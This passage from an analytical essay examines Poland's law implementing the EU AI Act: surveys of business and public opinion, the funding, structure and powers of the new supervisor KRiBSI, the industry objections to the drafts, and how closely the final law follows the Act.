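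The responses give only limited support to Mieczkowski's prediction that the Act would not slow business much, since more respondents expected it to limit innovation than not. The answers on competition come closest to his worry about a divided market, but they are also the hardest to interpret because, as the researchers point out, some respondents may have been thinking of rivals outside the EU.

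Some of the companies interviewed were considering dropping features, or whole products, that might count as high-risk under the Act. Another interviewee thought that regulation could not stifle innovation and that the market would manage. A developer of medical software wanted the rules, because a competitor could run the same application on Chinese servers and avoid most of the security costs.

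Smaller firms were less prepared. Only 45 percent of those with fewer than 250 employees had analysed the Act's effect on their business or started to do so, compared with 71 percent of larger ones. Poland Insight's *EY* (2026) reports that the consultancy EY got a similar result for medium and large companies. Over 70 percent were taking steps to comply, and 32 percent called compliance a barrier to introducing AI. EY sells compliance advice, but the 32 percent figure hardly suggests that most companies feel paralysed.

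The Polish public favoured regulation more than the business groups did. In a Digital Poland Foundation survey from late 2023, 46 percent wanted the EU, including Poland, to regulate AI significantly, even if this meant losing out on development and depending on the US and China. Only 13 percent took a different view, and 41 percent had no opinion, according to Poland Insight, which gives no sample size. Support was higher among people who knew about AI (54 percent) than among those who did not (36 percent), so ignorance of the technology does not explain the support.

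However, the question required people to choose between strong regulation and development. A few months later, the foundation's managing director told Newseria that they would hardly have to make that choice, at least with the AI Act.

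## How should Poland supervise AI, and what did it choose?

Mieczkowski does not appear to have commented in his own name on the Polish AI bill or on KRiBSI, the supervisor it created. The closest thing is a policy brief on digital regulators in general, *Finansowanie regulatorów do spraw cyfrowych w Unii Europejskiej* (2025), by Stępińska-Ustasiak and Mieczkowski. The Digital Poland Foundation's website credits the brief only to the foundation, but a research repository names both authors. The brief is therefore better evidence of his views than the unsigned papers of the associations around him, although he and Stępińska-Ustasiak wrote it before Poland had settled on a law.

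### Who should pay for a regulator?

Recent EU laws on platforms, data and AI have given national regulators a lot of extra work, such as registering companies and handling complaints. The Digital Poland Foundation's *Funding of digital regulators in the European Union*, a summary of the brief, describes three ways of organising this work. Spain set up a new agency, France and Sweden extended the powers of existing bodies, and Poland was planning a committee drawn from several institutions. An existing office can usually start sooner, but new tasks may overload it. A committee brings in more expertise but may leave it unclear who is responsible.

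The brief lists four ways to fund the regulator: levies on the supervised companies, the state budget, EU funds and grants, and private co-funding through out-of-court dispute resolution. It favours a mixture, as long as the regulator remains independent and transparent.

There is a good case for mixing funding sources, since each has a weakness. A government can cut a regulator's budget if it dislikes the regulator's decisions, and EU grants end when the project does. Dispute resolution fees make sense for platforms, whose users contest deleted posts, but the AI Act has no comparable system. Levies are hard to reconcile with the European AI Forum's requests for lower costs for start-ups.

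How hard a levy would hit small firms depends on its design. The European Commission already charges the largest online platforms a yearly supervision fee of at most 0.05 percent of their worldwide net income, and start-ups pay nothing. A flat levy would be much worse for small firms. KRiBSI may spend up to 23.74 million zł in 2027. If 1,000 companies shared half of that equally, each would pay almost 12,000 zł, or a little under €3,000. A start-up selling CV-screening software might notice that cost, though a bank wouldn't. A levy based on turnover would avoid most of this problem, but big companies like those that support the foundation would then pay most of it.

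The final law, *Ustawa o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (Dziennik Ustaw, 2026), funds KRiBSI from the state budget instead of through a levy. Firms pay only small fees for particular services. Spending may not exceed 9.3 million zł in 2026 and about 248 million zł over ten years.

The brief warns that even the best legislation "will remain dead" without enough money and staff. Poland's spending limits give some reason to worry about this. They rise by less than 2 percent in 2028, the first full year in which high-risk duties apply to uses such as hiring, and KRiBSI's chair has to cut costs if it is about to overspend.

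### A new body or an old one?

On 2 April 2024, the digital ministry asked the AI sector how Poland should supervise AI, along with three other questions, and received more than 50 replies, according to Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Przyszłość AI w Polsce* (2024). The ministry's first draft, dated 15 October 2024, proposed a new body, KRiBSI.

The main alternative to KRiBSI, the supervisor the ministry proposed, was the data protection office, UODO. The law firm GP Partners argued that UODO should oversee AI instead. It also called the bill's title misleading, because the draft was really about creating KRiBSI. UODO already handles complaints about automated decisions, and AI that screens CVs necessarily processes personal data. Article 74(8) of the AI Act also gives some support to the case for UODO, because it requires the supervisor of high-risk AI in policing, migration and the courts to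 be a data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence.

But much of the AI Act is about product safety, and knowing the GDPR doesn't help much with the emergency control of a lift. UODO would have needed new engineers as well as new powers, which is the kind of overload the brief describes.

Another option was to divide the work among existing regulators, as most EU countries have done. According to interface, of the 19 states that had designated or proposed their authorities by early 2026, only Poland and Lithuania chose a single market surveillance authority. The others used between two and 14 bodies. Of the two, only Poland created a new institution. Sector regulators know their markets, and a bank might prefer to deal with the financial supervisor it already has. But a start-up that sells the same tool to banks, broadcasters and shops could then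 have several supervisors in its home country alone.

Poland's answer was a compromise. KRiBSI has seven seats:

- a chair, whom the Sejm (the lower house of parliament) appoints for five years with the Senate's consent
- two deputies, whom the chair appoints after an open competition
- four members named by the competition and consumer office, the financial supervisor, the broadcasting council and the electronic communications office

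UODO has no seat, but it gives opinions on data protection in sandboxes and names one of the five people on the panel that selects the deputies. Decisions need a simple majority, so the four regulators' representatives could outvote the chair and both deputies if they voted together.

The ministry originally wanted a fully independent agency, but interface's brief describes fiscal objections to this plan. The February 2025 draft still gave KRiBSI its own office. Under the final law, a unit of the digital ministry does KRiBSI's administrative work and carries out its inspections. The unit's staff are legally independent when they act on KRiBSI's behalf, and parliament can dismiss the chair only on listed grounds. Still, the staff work in a ministry whose minister also controls the budget. This arrangement probably saves money, but it makes the independence condition in Article 74(8) harder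 to meet.

### From draft to working regulator

The ministry published further drafts of the bill in February, June and September 2025, so it was still unfinished when the EU's deadline for naming authorities passed in August. Polskie Radio reported that the lawyer Maria Dymitruk told the news agency PAP that firms might wrongly assume they did not yet have to obey the parts of the Act that already applied. The digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, replied that many other countries were late too.

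After the government adopted the bill, the Sejm passed it on 11 June 2026. Two weeks later the Senat, the upper house, proposed amendments in its *Uchwała w sprawie ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), including a one-month limit for its own vote on dismissing the chair. The final text dates from 3 July. President Karol Nawrocki signed it on 24 July, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Skargi na AI i piaskownice dla firm* (2026), and the official journal published it three days later. KRiBSI came into being in August, but the rules on inspections, complaints, individual opinions and fines took effect only in late October.

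The choice of chair drew some criticism. In Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog Polska's *Apel o jawny wybór przewodniczącego KRiBSI* (2026), 22 civil society organisations asked parliament to publish the list of candidates and hold a public hearing. Łozińska (2026) reported in *Kto pokieruje polskim nadzorem nad sztuczną inteligencją?* that the only candidate by 11 September was Pamela Krzypkowska. She was an official at the digital ministry and had been its contact person for the bill.

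The Senate held a hearing, and organisations asked Krzypkowska about KRiBSI's independence. She promised to put sandboxes first and to begin inspections with emotion-recognition systems at work and "undressing" apps, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026). Starting inspections there makes sense because the AI Act bans both practices, while most duties for high-risk systems will not apply for another year or more.

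The Komisja Rozwoju i Bezpieczeństwa Sztucznej Inteligencji (KRiBSI) is now working, at least in a basic form. By 2 November it had announced its first meeting and the launch of its online services, and was recruiting members for its advisory Social Council. KRiBSI can't fill its two deputy posts until the Council exists, because the Council has to name someone to the panel that selects the deputies. Until then KRiBSI has five members, exactly its quorum, so a single absence could hold up a decision.

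### What the industry objected to

*Uwagi do projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji (UC71)* (2025) contains more than 50 comments that KIGEiT, the electronics and telecoms chamber, sent the ministry on the February 2025 draft. KIGEiT's president, Stefan Kamiński, signed the covering letter, and Mieczkowski's name does not appear in the document. The chamber's general complaint was that KRiBSI would consist mainly of public bodies used to inspecting and punishing, with nobody from business or science. It wanted a regulator that would also support firms and settle their doubts about the law.

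Other chambers also had objections. In its *Opinia Krajowej Izby Gospodarczej do projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2024), Krajowa Izba Gospodarcza had rejected the October draft as inadequate to the state of the market. In the same week as KIGEiT, the technology chamber PIIT used its *Stanowisko do projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji (UC71)* (2025) to ask for members from business, science and non-governmental organisations. Cyfrowa Polska, an association easily confused with Mieczkowski's foundation, objected later that year to KRiBSI's powers and funding.

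The signed law compares with the main objections as follows:

| Objection | From | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| No seats for business or science | KIGEiT, PIIT, Cyfrowa Polska | Refused; they may nominate people to the Social Council |
| No open competition for the chair | KIGEiT | Refused; only the deputies go through one |
| Unclear status of "explanations" | KIGEiT | Partly resolved |
| Providers must report serious incidents within 24 hours | KIGEiT | Dropped |
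| KRiBSI could block a system on mere suspicion if a firm ignored a warning | KIGEiT | Dropped |
| Only 14 days to undo the effects of a breach | KIGEiT | Unchanged |
| KRiBSI could finance itself from fines | Cyfrowa Polska | Dropped; fines go to the state budget |
| Immediate withdrawal orders without a real chance of appeal | Cyfrowa Polska | Partly met; firms can appeal, but may have to withdraw the system first |

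KRiBSI will choose the Social Council's nine to 15 members. Chambers such as KIGEiT may nominate candidates, and so may foundations whose statutes cover AI or new technologies, probably including Mieczkowski's. KRiBSI doesn't have to follow the Council's opinions, but it must open proceedings against a firm if the Council requests this. KIGEiT had asked the ministry to delete that duty.

The dispute over withdrawal orders matters most to a firm with only one product. If KRiBSI finds a direct risk to people's lives, health, safety or fundamental rights, it can order a firm to withdraw a system and make the order immediately enforceable. The firm can appeal to a specialised court in Warsaw within a month, but an appeal automatically suspends only fines, so a start-up could lose its customers before it wins its case. Some power of this kind is hard to avoid if a system is dangerous, so the quality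 of KRiBSI's evidence will matter a great deal.

Ordinary cases move more slowly. KRiBSI normally inspects remotely and gives seven days' notice. If it finds a problem, it issues recommendations, usually with at least 30 days to comply. It generally opens proceedings only after that, and they may last six months. A firm that stops the breach and discloses everything can negotiate a settlement that cuts its fine by 20 to 70 percent, or by up to 90 percent if it reported itself.

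### Opinions, explanations and sandboxes

Individual opinions are probably the most useful part of the law for a small firm. Suppose the start-up sells a tool that only converts CVs into a standard format, and it believes the AI Act's exemption for narrow procedural tasks applies. It can ask KRiBSI for an opinion by describing the tool, setting out its own legal view and paying 150 zł. KRiBSI has 30 days to answer, or 60 in particularly complicated cases. If it misses the deadline, the start-up's view legally counts as KRiBSI's own opinion.

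The opinion binds KRiBSI, and the start-up can't suffer for following it. KRiBSI may later change an opinion that turns out to be wrong, but the firm keeps its protection for the time before the change. The rule on silence also makes the budget more important, because an understaffed KRiBSI would be slow and so end up approving whatever firms had proposed.

KIGEiT had asked how "explanations" would differ from these opinions. The final law partly answers this. Explanations are meant to help ensure that the rules are applied uniformly, and KRiBSI can issue them on request or on its own initiative. The law does not expressly protect a firm that relies on an explanation, but an explanation can override an opinion. If the start-up receives a favourable opinion in January and KRiBSI publishes a contradictory explanation in June, KRiBSI may declare the opinion expired, and the start-up has no separate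 right to challenge that step.

KRiBSI will also run regulatory sandboxes that firms compete to join. A sandbox lasts six to 12 months and is free for small and medium-sized firms, while larger companies pay at most four times the monthly minimum wage. Within 90 days of receiving confirmation that it took part, a firm can ask for a free individual opinion on the system it tested, and KRiBSI must answer within 14 days. This is fairly close to the support KIGEiT wanted, but it falls short of the presumption of compliance the European AI Forum requested, because KRiBSI may still give an unfavourable opinion.

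### Does the law pass his 2024 test?

The Polish law mostly matches Mieczkowski's 2024 advice to stick to the provisions of the AI Act. It adds no requirements for the CV-screening start-up's software, and the maximum fines for breaching the Act are those set in the Act itself.

The 24-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents would have failed the test. Article 73 of the AI Act normally gives providers up to 15 days, with shorter limits for the most serious cases, and KIGEiT pointed out that Poland had no need to regulate the matter again. The deadline was still in the bill in September 2025, when Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's impact assessment, *Ustawa o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2025), treated it as an exception. Its removal brought the law much closer to what Mieczkowski had recommended, though there is no sign that he played a part in it.

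Most of what the law adds is procedure. A firm facing a fine has 14 days to give KRiBSI the financial data it needs to calculate the amount. Obstructing an inspection or ignoring an order to withdraw a dangerous system can lead to a court fine or a non-custodial sentence. The AI Act largely leaves such rules to member states, and a supervisor would be rather weak without them.

The sandbox rules may instead be looser than the AI Act. KRiBSI can let participants deviate from certain requirements of the Act, including those on technical documentation, training data and conformity assessment. Article 57 of the Act protects participants from fines, but it doesn't clearly let a national authority waive the requirements. If Poland grants many waivers and Germany doesn't, firms will face different rules in the two countries, even though neither has added a duty.

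A faithful national law also cannot prevent authorities from reading the same rules differently. In Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Tabela uwag do projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji (UC71)*, NCBR, the state research-funding agency, raised the concern that firms would have to seek certification separately in each country and receive conflicting decisions. It proposed coordination and mutual recognition. Similarly, KRiBSI may agree in its 150 zł opinion that the start-up's CV tool is not high-risk, but the Bundesnetzagentur can still disagree when the start-up begins selling it in Germany.
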